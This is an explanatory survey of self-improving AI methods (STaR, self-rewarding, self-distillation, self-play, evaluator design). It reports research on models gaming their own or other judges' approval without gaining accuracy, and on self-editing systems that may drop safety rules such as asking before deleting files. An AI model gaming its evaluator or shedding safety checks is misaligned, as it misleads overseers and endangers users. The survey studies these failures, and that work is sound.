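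Repeated rewriting can also remove useful content. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) found that models rewriting skills without outside feedback tend to drop the knowledge they do not already have, and rarely restore it. This knowledge is what makes a skill useful, and the model cannot recall it once it is gone from the file. Leaving the text unchanged and marking the passages that contain such knowledge raised pass rates by 4.8 points on average, and all six agents tested improved.

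Safety instructions are vulnerable for a similar reason. A rule that an agent must ask before deleting a customer's files adds steps and seldom raises a benchmark score. An editor may cut it to shorten the prompt, and a system that removes components that bring no measurable gain, as RRSI does, could remove it too unless the tests check for it. An October 2026 survey of safety in self-improving AI warns that safety behaviour can drift without an attacker. Even if each edit is a reasonable response to the scores, the agent can end up less careful than the one its developers approved.

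Zhang, Hu and colleagues raise the same concern about benchmarks that leave out safety, although they found no harmful behaviour in their agents. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change. Developers can use this record to trace a fault to the edit that introduced it and return to an earlier version. They also suggest including a part that the system cannot modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest.

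## Training on self-generated data, rewards and problems

Editing a harness does not change the model's weights. Changing the weights requires training material, much of which a model can produce itself. It can write the reasoning it trains on, grade its own answers, act as its own teacher or invent the problems. Each task the model takes over saves human work but removes a source of outside correction.

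### Learning from reasoning that worked

Questions with known answers are much easier to collect than worked solutions, which people have to write by hand. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, therefore had a model write the solutions and used the known answers to choose among them:

1. Generate: the model sees about ten worked examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for each question.
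2. Filter: the system keeps the reasoning only if the answer is right.
3. Rationalise: for each question the model got wrong, the system reveals the right answer and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. The system then deletes the hint, as if the model had solved the problem unaided.
4. Fine-tune: the system trains the original model on everything it kept. The new model starts the next round at the first step.

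The objective is the expected number of right answers,

J = Σ E[1(ŷ = y)],

where ŷ is the model's answer, y is the known answer, and 1(…) equals 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all the questions. A wrong attempt adds nothing to J, so filtering approximates reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 36.6% to 72.5%, compared with 60.0% when it was trained on the answers without reasoning and 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times as large. On sums of up to five digits, its accuracy reached 89.5% after 16 rounds. School mathematics was harder. Its score there rose from 3.1% to 10.1% after 36 rounds, and to 10.7% after ten more rounds with rationalisation.

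Without rationalisation, the loop stalls when the model stops solving new training problems, because it learns nothing from failed attempts. Even with rationalisation, the final mathematics model had trained on only 28.7% of the available problems.

A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. On a question with five options, a model that guesses at random is right 20% of the time, and the filter keeps those correct guesses. Zelikman and colleagues tried to collect more solutions by making the model's output more random, but this let through more bad reasoning. On addition problems, the written working degenerated into nonsense and learning stalled. Chen, Wang and Qu's July 2026 survey describes a later method, ReST-MCTS*, that addresses this by scoring the intermediate steps. *EpiCaR* (2026) points out that STaR's focus on accuracy often also makes a model's confidence a poorer guide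 to whether its answer is right.

STaR's scores are now out of date, but its basic idea is still used. According to *LongZero* (2026), reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards has become the standard way to train models to reason. As in STaR, the model writes its own reasoning and something outside the model checks the answer.

### When the filter makes mistakes

If nobody knows the answers, the filter has to be a judge, which will sometimes reject right answers and accept wrong ones. It can still be useful. Let p be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the filter passes, and b the share of wrong answers that it passes. The accuracy among the kept answers is

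p′ = ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are right, and a filter passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 36 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 75% of the kept answers are right. If training makes the model match that rate each time, the kept answers are 93% right after a second round and 98% after a third. Each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 4.5, which is the pass rate for right answers divided by the pass rate for wrong ones.

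This calculation assumes that the filter is equally reliable on every problem. Suppose instead that on one problem in five, the filter passes 90% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The table tracks both kinds of problem, again assuming that training reproduces the mix of answers the filter kept for each problem.

| Round | Right on ordinary problems | Right where the filter prefers the wrong answer | Right overall | Problems solved at least once in ten attempts |
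|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 40% | 99% |
| 1 | 75% | 13% | 63% | 95% |
| 2 | 93% | 3% | 75% | 86% |
| 3 | 98% | 1% | 79% | 81% |

Overall accuracy nearly doubles but can never exceed 80%. The model almost loses the ability to solve a fifth of the problems, each of which it originally got right in two attempts out of five. This is hard to predict from the filter's average reliability, since at the start the filter accepts 76% of right answers and only 34% of wrong ones.

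Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much models can gain from filtering their own answers. Their main quantity is the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f),

where f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that checks them, and J is the average true score. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. In the first example above, the gap is 35 points in the first round, 18 in the second and 5 in the third.

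They measured this before training because fine-tuning can raise scores for other reasons. Two of their models improved more in the first round than the filter could explain, because the models also learned to write answers in the format the test required.

Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and checked each answer once. Very small models generally gained nothing from filtering. For larger models, the gain from filtering, as a share of the remaining room for improvement, grew with the computation used in their original training, at least with the more reliable checking methods.

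The gap also depended on the task. On trivia questions it stayed below one percentage point for models of every size, presumably because checking a fact requires knowing it. On small Sudoku puzzles, 8.8% of a 72-billion-parameter model's answers were right, compared with 25.8% of the answers it kept. Smaller models in the same family gained almost nothing, even though a Sudoku solution is simple to check in principle.

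When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They also counted how many problems the 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in k attempts. Over the rounds, this number rose for small k and fell for large k, as in the table. They suggest that the model converged on wrong answers because it could not recognise rare right ones. Newer models may keep improving for longer, but a filter with systematic errors would still limit them.

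### Learning from the model's own grades

Many requests, such as writing a polite complaint, have no single right answer to check against. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model grade its own responses. They started by training Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. They then repeated the following steps:

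1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests.
2. The model in training writes four responses to each request.
3. The same model grades each response out of five for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It does so three times, and the system averages the grades.
4. The system pairs the best and worst responses and trains the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other.

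On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.94% of these comparisons after the initial training, 15.38% after one round of self-rewarding and 20.44% after two. Yuan and colleagues stopped there and expect the improvement to level off in practice.

The model also became a slightly better judge during self-rewarding. Before it had seen any grading examples, it agreed with human rankings of two responses 65.1% of the time. Training on the examples raised this to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-rewarding raised it to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Most of the improvement came from data based on human rankings, but the self-rewarding rounds helped even though they added no grading examples.

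The responses more than doubled in length over the same period. Evaluators often favour longer responses, so this may account for some of the higher win rate. Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 requests, which is some evidence that the responses did improve. However, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds.

The loop was less self-contained than its name suggests, because another company's model, Claude 2, compared successive versions on 253 examples during training to help decide when to stop. Without such a check, a model that shares its judge's misconceptions may learn to repeat them.

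### Learning from a better-informed copy

On-policy self-distillation turns the model into its own teacher by giving one copy extra information. Chen, Wang and Qu found no papers on it from before 2026, but dozens by July of that year. "On-policy" means that the student trains on its own attempts instead of solutions written by someone else. The method works as follows:

1. The student attempts a problem.
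2. The teacher, which has the same weights, receives the problem, the attempt and some extra information, such as a reference solution or verified feedback.
3. At each point in the attempt, the teacher calculates how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, although the student never sees the extra information.

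The quantity to minimise over an attempt of n tokens is

L = D(T₁, S₁) + D(T₂, S₂) + … + D(Tₙ, Sₙ),

where Sₜ is the student's set of probabilities for token t, Tₜ is the teacher's, and D measures the difference between them.

Suppose the student multiplies 17 by 24 and writes 340 + 58, when the second number should be 68. A right-or-wrong reward indicates only that the final answer is wrong. A teacher model given the correct solution assigns a high probability to 68 at that point and a low one to 58, so the training signal is strongest where the mistake occurred. STaR's rationalisation step also reveals the answer to the model, but it trains the model on new text written with that hint, whereas self-distillation corrects the text the student wrote without it.

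Chen, Wang and Qu call this the most closed training loop in routine use because even the teaching signal comes from the model. The probabilities do come from the model, but the loop still depends on outside knowledge if the extra information is a solution written by a person.

The survey describes several ways the method fails, but gives no typical gain or number of rounds. One failure is style drift. A teacher that already knows the answer writes shorter, more direct text than a student that has to find it, so their probabilities differ mostly in matters of style. Training on this difference can make the student's responses drastically shorter or destabilise the whole run.

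According to another study in the survey, the basic recipe consistently fails on models that reason at length because it disrupts the reflection it is supposed to strengthen. In the multiplication example, the student might benefit from writing "let me check 17 × 4", but the teacher doesn't need to check, so it may give those words a low probability.

Researchers now treat the choice of extra information given to the teacher as one of the main design decisions. For example, if a teacher receives a text description of an image, it can guide the student without using the image. The student then learns to guess from language instead of using the image.

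### Inventing the problems

All of these methods still need a supply of problems or requests. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model invent programming problems and solve them, with the programming language Python as the verifier. Each task has three parts: a program, an input and an output. With the median function from the opening section, the input might be [1, 2, 3, 4] and the output 2.5. Hiding different parts produces three kinds of problem:

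- Deduction: predict the output from the program and the input.
- Abduction: find an input that makes the program produce the given output. The list [2, 3] would also be accepted for 2.5.
- Induction: write a program from a description and some pairs of inputs and outputs. The program must also work on pairs that the solver has not seen.

Each step of training proceeds as follows:

1. Propose: the model sees some of its earlier tasks and writes a different one.
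2. Validate: Python runs the proposed program. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain sensitive software packages or give different outputs on two runs.
3. Solve: the model attempts the problem several times, and Python checks the answers.
4. Update: training rewards the model for both proposing and solving.

If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing a task is

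r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

The reward for solving a task is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with penalties for badly formatted responses. The overall objective is to maximise

J = E[r(propose) + λ r(solve)],

where λ sets the relative importance of the two roles. Zhao and colleagues say that this favours tasks of moderate difficulty, but the formula actually gives the largest reward to the hardest tasks that the model sometimes solves. A task with one success in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one with four successes earns 0.5.

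Training began with a single trivial program that returns its input. It raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model's average score across coding and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-curated mathematics problems, averaged 48.6% but scored higher in mathematics, with 41.6% against 39.1%.

Larger models gained more, with improvements of 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On tasks similar to those in training, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the other two kept improving. A different base model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained only 3.2 points from inventing its own problems, compared with 4.5 from an existing method that uses human-curated ones.

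"Zero" means that this stage of training uses no human-written problems. The base models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code, so these experiments do not show a model learning to reason from scratch.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended self-play to mathematics problems in ordinary language, which Python cannot check directly. It uses two copies of one model, a challenger that writes problems and a solver that answers them. Training rewards the challenger for problems near the limit of the solver's ability. The solver then answers each new problem several times and trains on its most common answer, which is treated as correct.

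The project page for *R-Zero* gives results for two Qwen3 base models. The overall score averages mathematics with three tests of general reasoning.

| Stage | 4B model, mathematics | 4B model, overall | 8B model, mathematics | 8B model, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.6 | 27.1 | 49.2 | 34.5 |
| Problems from an untrained challenger | 44.4 | 30.8 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| R-Zero, round 1 | 48.1 | 34.3 | 53.4 | 37.9 |
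| R-Zero, round 2 | 48.4 | 34.9 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
| R-Zero, round 3 | 49.1 | 34.6 | 54.7 | 38.7 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. The 4B model's overall score rose by less than a point in the second round and fell slightly in the third, while the 8B model kept making small gains. Training on problems from an untrained challenger produced nearly half of each model's total gain. Much of the benefit therefore came from practising on self-written problems rather than from improving the challenger.

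The majority vote is a weak point because it tends to give the least reliable labels to the most useful problems. An answer that the solver gives eight times out of eight is more likely to be right than one that wins five to three. But the challenger learns to write problems near the limit of the solver's ability, where a five-to-three split is expected. Absolute Zero avoids this difficulty by running the model's programs in Python to get their true outputs.

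Progress is also hard to measure when the problems keep changing. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, alternates between five training steps for the challenger and ten for the solver. The solver's score drops sharply whenever the challenger supplies new questions, because the new questions are harder. The solver may therefore be improving even when its score falls, so only a separate, fixed test can show whether it has improved.

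Researchers have since adapted the approach to other tasks. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents to search for information, and reports that they match or exceed strong baselines trained on human-curated questions and answers. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a coder whose programs draw the images the solver must reason about, and reports gains on a wide range of visual tests. *LongZero* extends the method to reasoning over long documents. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) does not train the challenger, and uses the current solver to guide the choice of problems. R-Zero's results with an untrained challenger make this reasonable to try.

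### New abilities or sharper old ones

One explanation for these gains is that training brings out abilities the model already has. The theory of "sharpening" developed by Audrey Huang and colleagues makes this precise for a model that uses its own probabilities as its reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses such a reward,

r(y) = log π(y),

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to response y. A common form of reinforcement learning multiplies each response's old probability by e^(r/β), where β controls how closely the new model must stay to the old one. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, the result is

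π′(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 1, training squares the old probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%. If three possible responses have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, they become about 66%, 24% and 11% after one round, and 87%, 11% and 2% after two. The model becomes more consistent, which raises its accuracy if the most likely response is right and lowers it if that response is wrong. A response that had zero probability before training still cannot appear afterward.

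Several results fit this account. Chen, Wang and Qu describe LaTRO, a method that improves reasoning without any outside reward, and another method that improves a model's code by training it on its own samples without checking whether the programs work. Since neither method adds new information, the gains must come from what is already in the model. In *Mind the Gap*, the number of problems a model can solve given many attempts falls with training, which also suggests that training concentrates probability on fewer answers. Yuan and colleagues conclude from small gains in mathematics that self-rewarding mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

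STaR's arithmetic results are harder to explain this way. GPT-J started with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums and close to zero on longer ones. Without rationalisation, it generally learned each length only after mastering the one before. In a further experiment with longer sums, it solved many nine- and ten-digit ones, although it had never seen any that long in training.

Learning in stages can produce solutions that sampling would never find in practice. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it would solve the whole problem once in ten billion attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model solves the long problem about 35% of the time. Almost any text has some probability under a language model, so a nonzero probability of producing a solution doesn't show that the ability was already present.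 The sharpening account is informative only if it specifies how likely a solution has to be at the start.

The source of the reward probably matters most. When the reward comes from the model's own probabilities, training literally sharpens those probabilities. Known answers and program outputs add new information, and many rounds of selecting on them can take a model well beyond what it could do before. Zhao and colleagues scored only one answer per problem in Absolute Zero, so their results don't show whether training gave the model new abilities or sharpened those it had. A better test would give the base model thousands of attempts at the problems that only the trained model solves.

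This kind of training may be unable to bring out some abilities. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a study that found a class of procedures models can carry out but cannot learn from written examples of the steps.

### Collapse and narrowing

Training can be unstable even when the reward is correct. Lin trained code models over a series of campaigns using REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning, and their success rate collapsed under a simple pass-or-fail reward.

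Two standard kinds of precaution did not prevent the collapse. One penalises the model if its outputs move too far from those of an earlier version. The other protects weights that were important for earlier tasks. Because the reward was correct, Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that training dynamics alone can make a model worse.

The survey does not explain the mechanism in detail, but a loop that trains on its own attempts can have difficulty recovering from a bad update. If the update makes most attempts fail, the next batch contains few successes to learn from. STaR limits this danger by restarting from the original weights in every round, so damage from one round does not carry over directly into the next model's weights.

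Self-play can also run out of useful problems. A challenger may find a narrow type of problem that reliably earns a reward and produce many variations on it. For example, if the solver gets about half of four-digit multiplications right, the challenger could keep changing the digits. The solver would get better at multiplication and learn little else. Model collapse is a different problem, in which models trained on synthetic data over several generations lose the rarer kinds of output.

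Absolute Zero tries to keep its problems varied by showing the model earlier tasks and asking it for a different one. Other researchers train several groups of models that evaluate each other, so that no group relies entirely on its own judgement. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver.

According to one study in the survey, self-play depends on two controls and normally collapses if either fails. Data gating determines which problems and solutions enter the training set, and reward grounding ties the reward to something outside the model. Absolute Zero gates its data by checking proposed programs and grounds its reward in Python's outputs. R-Zero's reward is much more weakly grounded because its labels come from a majority vote among the solver's own answers. This may help explain why its gains shrank so quickly, but nobody has isolated that cause, and harder problems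 or limited model size could have had the same effect.

Grounding also cannot replace gating. If Python marks a million nearly identical multiplication problems, every reward will be accurate, but the training set will still be poor.

### Scientific amnesia

A model can improve over many rounds while the process that trains it stays the same. Lin, Wang and colleagues found this "scientific amnesia" in pipelines that repeatedly apply DPO to new sets of preference data.

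Suppose a company's third campaign makes its model too wordy because the preferred responses in the data were mostly long. The company fixes this by training on shorter responses. In the terms used earlier, this improves the learner but not the improver. The weights now favour concise writing, but they contain no usable record of why the model became wordy or how to balance the next dataset. Unless somebody writes this down, the fourth campaign can repeat the mistake.

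Chen, Wang and Qu attribute the problem to judging only results. A high score shows that a campaign worked but not which decisions made it work, so it gives little guidance for the next one. They compare improvement based on results to a running cost, paid again for each new problem, and improvement in procedures to a reusable investment.

The hyperagents in the previous section avoided some of this waste by keeping notes on what earlier edits had done. A training pipeline could do the same by recording its data, settings, predictions and failures, and checking that record before each new campaign. Lasting improvements in method would then be kept in the harness around the training process, where people can inspect them, while the weights would hold the results.

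## Self-evaluation and the quality of the improvement signal

Chen, Wang and Qu regard a loop, whether it edits a harness or retrains a model, as a bet that some automatic signal can stand in for human judgement. That bet is much safer with some evaluators than with others, and researchers have begun to improve evaluators with the same kinds of loop that evaluators supervise.

### How evaluators work and how they err

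A proof checker confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Errors can occur when somebody translates a problem into the formal language. If a mathematician wants a result about all whole numbers but mistakenly limits the formal statement to positive ones, the checker will accept a correct proof of the narrower result. Most tasks, such as writing a good complaint letter, have no formal statement.

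Tests can miss faults on inputs they don't include, such as the empty list in the median example. If a model misreads the task and also writes the tests for its own program, the tests may contain the same mistake, so the wrong program passes.

Reward models typically learn from comparisons. People choose the better of two responses, and training adjusts the model so that its scores predict their choices:

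P(people prefer a to b) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

where r is the score. If one response scores a point higher than another, the model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. The model learns whatever features predict people's choices. If people often pick the longer response, it may reward length even where the extra words add nothing.

An outcome reward model scores only the finished answer, while a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. If a solution contains two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out, an outcome model would probably give it full marks, but a process model could mark down the two faulty steps. Chen, Wang and Qu credit Lightman and colleagues with showing that process scores work better than outcome scores. The drawback is the labor of labeling each step, which much later research tries to automate.

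A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given instructions for grading. In early measurements, it agreed with people about 80% of the time, but it favoured long responses, its own responses, and responses in particular positions, such as the first of two. A loop that optimises against the judge will tend to drift towards the cases where the judge and people disagree.

Rubrics break the judgement into criteria, often with a pass or fail for each. A rubric for the complaint letter might ask whether it names the product, gives the date of purchase and requests a refund. *Prosa* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, explains the advantage over a single overall score, which makes the judge weigh many qualities at once, so the result is hard to reproduce and the reasons for it are hard to see. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026), rubric-based feedback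 raised research agents' accuracy by 8% to 11% on difficult parts of two benchmarks.

Splitting a judgement into sub-questions does not necessarily make it more accurate. *SESSE* (2026) describes a method that derives the sub-questions from a judge's past errors. With capable judges, it did about as well as asking for one overall verdict, but needed roughly 282 model calls per example. The sub-questions make a judge's mistakes easier to trace, but they are a poor substitute for running a program, which was the main reason the method did worse on code and reasoning.

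The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own confidence, which developers can measure from the probability it assigns to an answer or from how often repeated attempts agree. This signal has some basis, since one study in the July 2026 survey found a pattern in models' internal activity that tracks whether an attempt is on course. But Tan and colleagues, whose work the survey also describes, found that rewards tied to confidence reinforce the mistakes a model is most sure about.

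### A ranking of the signals

Chen, Wang and Qu arrange these signals in four levels, from most to least reliable: proof checkers and similar formal tools; tests and other results of running a program; learned judges, including reward models and prompted judges; and the model's own confidence. Rubrics lie between formal tools and free-form judges. The less reliable levels cover a wider range of tasks, since a model can assign a confidence to any answer.

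They also claim that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal is more reliable. Their best examples are AlphaEvolve and FunSearch, which both score candidate programs automatically. FunSearch is the earlier system and found new mathematical constructions. They call this relationship "a qualitative pattern" and "not a measured law". They did not measure how reliable each signal was and compare that with the size of the improvement.

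Measurement may explain part of the pattern. Improvement is easier to demonstrate where answers are easy to check, so a loop that made a model much better at writing poetry might produce little convincing evidence of the improvement.

Some cases fit the ranking badly. A correct pass-or-fail reward belongs near the top, but Lin's code models collapsed under one. Near the bottom, *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports gains for models that had only questions, with no answers, tools or stronger teacher. Each model wrote candidate solutions, checked them itself and trained on the ones it accepted. In one pair of results, scores rose by 2.7 and 6.4 points. The trained models usually outperformed original models that applied the same checks during use.

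The collapse is the more serious exception because it means a good signal is not enough for improvement. The gains from self-checking are modest, and the checks may not account for all of them, since another method in the survey improved a model's code by training the model on its own unchecked samples.

### How optimising a proxy fails

Judges and reward models are measurable proxies for the quality people care about. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a system optimises a proxy increasingly hard. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, then optimised a language model against the proxies.

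Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original, a standard measure of how far the model's outputs have moved. When the system picked the highest-scoring of n responses, the gain in true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and with reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α reflects how quickly true reward rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. Both numbers were fitted separately for each method. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the first formula, true reward peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. Picking from more responses than that lowers true reward, although the proxy's score continues to rise.

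Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a newer experiment in which the model was its own judge:

1. Write: a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters writes four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions. A restrictive answer format leaves it little room to reason, which keeps its accuracy near 20%.
2. Judge: the same model accepts or rejects each answer without seeing the right one.
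3. Train: the model trains with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The loop then runs a second time.
4. Audit: a program compares the model's answers to 1,319 other questions with the right answers, which neither the judge nor the training procedure ever sees.

The judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. To test whether the training method was the cause, Zhou repeated the experiment, rewarding correct answers instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy then rose by about three points and the judge's scores were no more inflated than before, so the problem came from optimising against the judge.

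One obvious remedy is to use a different judge, so Zhou had several other models grade the same answers. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers each model accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the model itself | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

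The last row is the most worrying. A panel of models from three companies accepted more than half of the wrong answers, even though any member could veto an answer. Training against the panel raised its acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, and a 14-billion-parameter judge that was not used in the training also accepted wrong answers more often.

Earlier researchers had fooled strong judges with trivial strings of text. These answers, by contrast, were tidy and on average shorter than before, but their arithmetic was wrong.

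A little algebra shows when a system is most exposed. As with the filter in the previous section, let p be the share of answers that are right, and a and b the shares of right and wrong ones that the judge accepts. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy is

gap = b(1 − p) − (1 − a)p,

which can never exceed 1 − p. At 20% accuracy, the judge can overstate performance by up to 80 points, but at 84% by no more than 16. When Zhou let the model reason at length, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was only nine points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the judge did not overstate accuracy at all. This is only partly reassuring, because self-improvement is most useful on problems that the model usually gets wrong.

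The effect is also less consistent than the main result suggests. With Gemma as both writer and judge, only three of five runs showed it, and with Llama it was weaker. But it can occur without any training. On programming problems, letting a judge pick the best of 16 programs widened the gap from 20 to 59 points, while the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

### The self-confirming loop

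Suppose a shirt costs $20 after a 20% discount, and a model is asked for the original price. The right answer is $25. Adding 20% to $20 gives $24, which is wrong but looks reasonable. If the model sometimes answers $24 and sometimes $400, a judge that evaluates answers by how reasonable they look will accept $24 and reject $400. Training then replaces the obvious mistakes with plausible ones. The pass rate rises although the model is right no more often than before, and the next round starts with more answers of $24.

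In a self-confirming loop, the generator and evaluator share errors, so the evaluator rewards the generator's mistakes. Chen, Wang and Qu attribute this to shared weights, since the same weights that produce a wrong answer also lead the model to accept it. Zhou's results suggest that the problem extends beyond shared weights, because models trained separately by different companies accepted many of the same mistakes.

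The problem also arises outside language. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* warns that agreement between a robot's prediction and its evaluation is not strong evidence if both come from the same imagined movement. A robot that underestimates how slippery a cup is may predict a secure grip and then score the imagined grip as secure.

Zhou found a remedy that works in some cases. A judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on a smaller set of 128 questions. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, it accepted only 1.2%. The model's answer was visible both times, so the difference came from committing to an answer first. In a related version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer. Using that verdict as the training reward kept the judge from accepting wrong answers, but accuracy still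 did not improve.

The remedy depends on a judge that can solve the problem. If the judge solves a share s of problems, and its mistakes are independent of the answer it is grading, it accepts at most 1 − s of the wrong answers. Here the judge solved 93% of the problems, compared with 20% for the same model in the restrictive format. Such a large advantage is unlikely when a model works at the limit of its ability. On the programming problems, committing to a solution first made a weak 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse but improved larger judges.

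This result complicates the ranking of signals. The same judge went from nearly useless to nearly perfect when its procedure changed, so knowing that a signal comes from a "learned judge" explains little of its reliability.

### Training the model to judge

A more ambitious response is to make the evaluator part of what improves. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, the model's grading improved only as a side effect of training it to respond. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) introduces direct training for the judge, with one model in three roles:

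1. Actor: the model writes seven responses to each request.
2. Judge: it grades each response out of five, eleven separate times. The average grades determine which responses to prefer in training, with an adjustment in favour of shorter ones.
3. Meta-judge: for each request, the system takes the response whose grades vary most. The model compares pairs of its own judgements of that response and picks the better one, seeing each pair in both orders.
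4. Train: DPO uses the preferred responses to train the actor and the preferred judgements to train the judge.

The experiment started from Llama 3 8B, which was first trained on judgements based on human rankings. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4% over the whole procedure. Self-rewarding with the same control on length but no meta-judge reached 35.5%, so training the judge appears to add about four points. However, GPT-4 decided the winners, so the measured gains depend on another model's judgement.

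The meta-judge soon developed its own biases. When two judgements gave different grades, it chose the higher grade 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge learned to give higher grades, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five, which left little room to distinguish good responses from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two of four rounds. The judge's agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the gain did not last.

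Adding a meta-judge therefore shifted part of the problem from the judge to the meta-judge. A meta-meta-judge could grade the meta-judge, but if it were the same model, it would probably prefer high grades too.

### Teaching a verifier with the answers

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, used outside information to train the evaluator. (Their "verifier" has no soundness guarantee, so it is a judge in the sense used here.) Finding a flaw in a plausible proof is hard, but it becomes much easier with a correct solution alongside. Their method uses that difference:

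1. The model attempts a problem.
2. A teacher copy of the model sees the attempt and a reference solution, and writes a verdict with feedback.
3. A student copy sees only the attempt. Training moves its verdicts and feedback towards the teacher's, by the on-policy self-distillation described in the previous section.
4. A further reward goes to the student when its verdict matches whether the final answer is right.

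The combined objective is

L = L(distillation) + λ L(verdict),

where λ sets the weight of the further reward. During use, the student works without reference solutions. It criticises an attempt, the generator revises it, and the process repeats for up to 20 rounds or until the student accepts.

An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 1.5% of the science problems it found hardest when working alone, 2.1% when an untrained copy checked its work, and 21.0% when a trained copy did. A Qwen3 model with about 30 times as many parameters solved 8.0% unaided. That comparison somewhat favors the smaller model, which had many attempts while the larger one had only one, but the untrained checker had the same number of rounds and added almost nothing. On mathematics, the scores the untrained checker gave kept rising while accuracy stalled, much as in Zhou's experiment.

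Wu and Raghunathan then trained the generator inside this loop. Its first attempts also improved, solving 47.7% of the easier group of mathematics problems without the checker, up from 36.7%. Continuing the previous training had brought no gain. The generator's reward still depended on whether its final answer matched the known one, so neither the generator nor the checker had to rely on its own assessment of what was correct.

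Chen, Wang and Qu ask whether self-training a verifier removes the circularity it is meant to solve or only moves it elsewhere. In this experiment the method mostly avoids the circularity because it uses external reference solutions. It has not yet been shown to work on problems with no known solution.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, extend agents that rewrite their own code. The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, according to which species must keep evolving because their competitors do. Their system improves agents and evaluators together, but changes the evaluator only at set points:

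1. Freeze: during one stretch of the search, called an epoch, a single evaluator grades all the agents.
2. Challenge: meanwhile, the system edits copies of the evaluator and scores them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels.
3. Replace: at the end of the epoch, the best copy takes over if it scores higher on the anchor than the current evaluator.
4. Erase: the system discards every score that depended on the old evaluator, and regrades old agents when the search returns to them.

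The comparison in the third step uses a cautious estimate, such as the fifth percentile of the range of plausible success rates. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 examples gets an estimate of about 64%, while one that is right on 85 of 100 gets about 78%. This makes it harder for a lucky newcomer to take over. If Q is an evaluator's true score on the anchor and every estimate is within η of it, then

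Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

If estimates are accurate to within two points, a replacement could be at most four points worse. This guarantee covers only the examples in the anchor, so an evaluator could do well on those and still misjudge the unfamiliar work of later agents.

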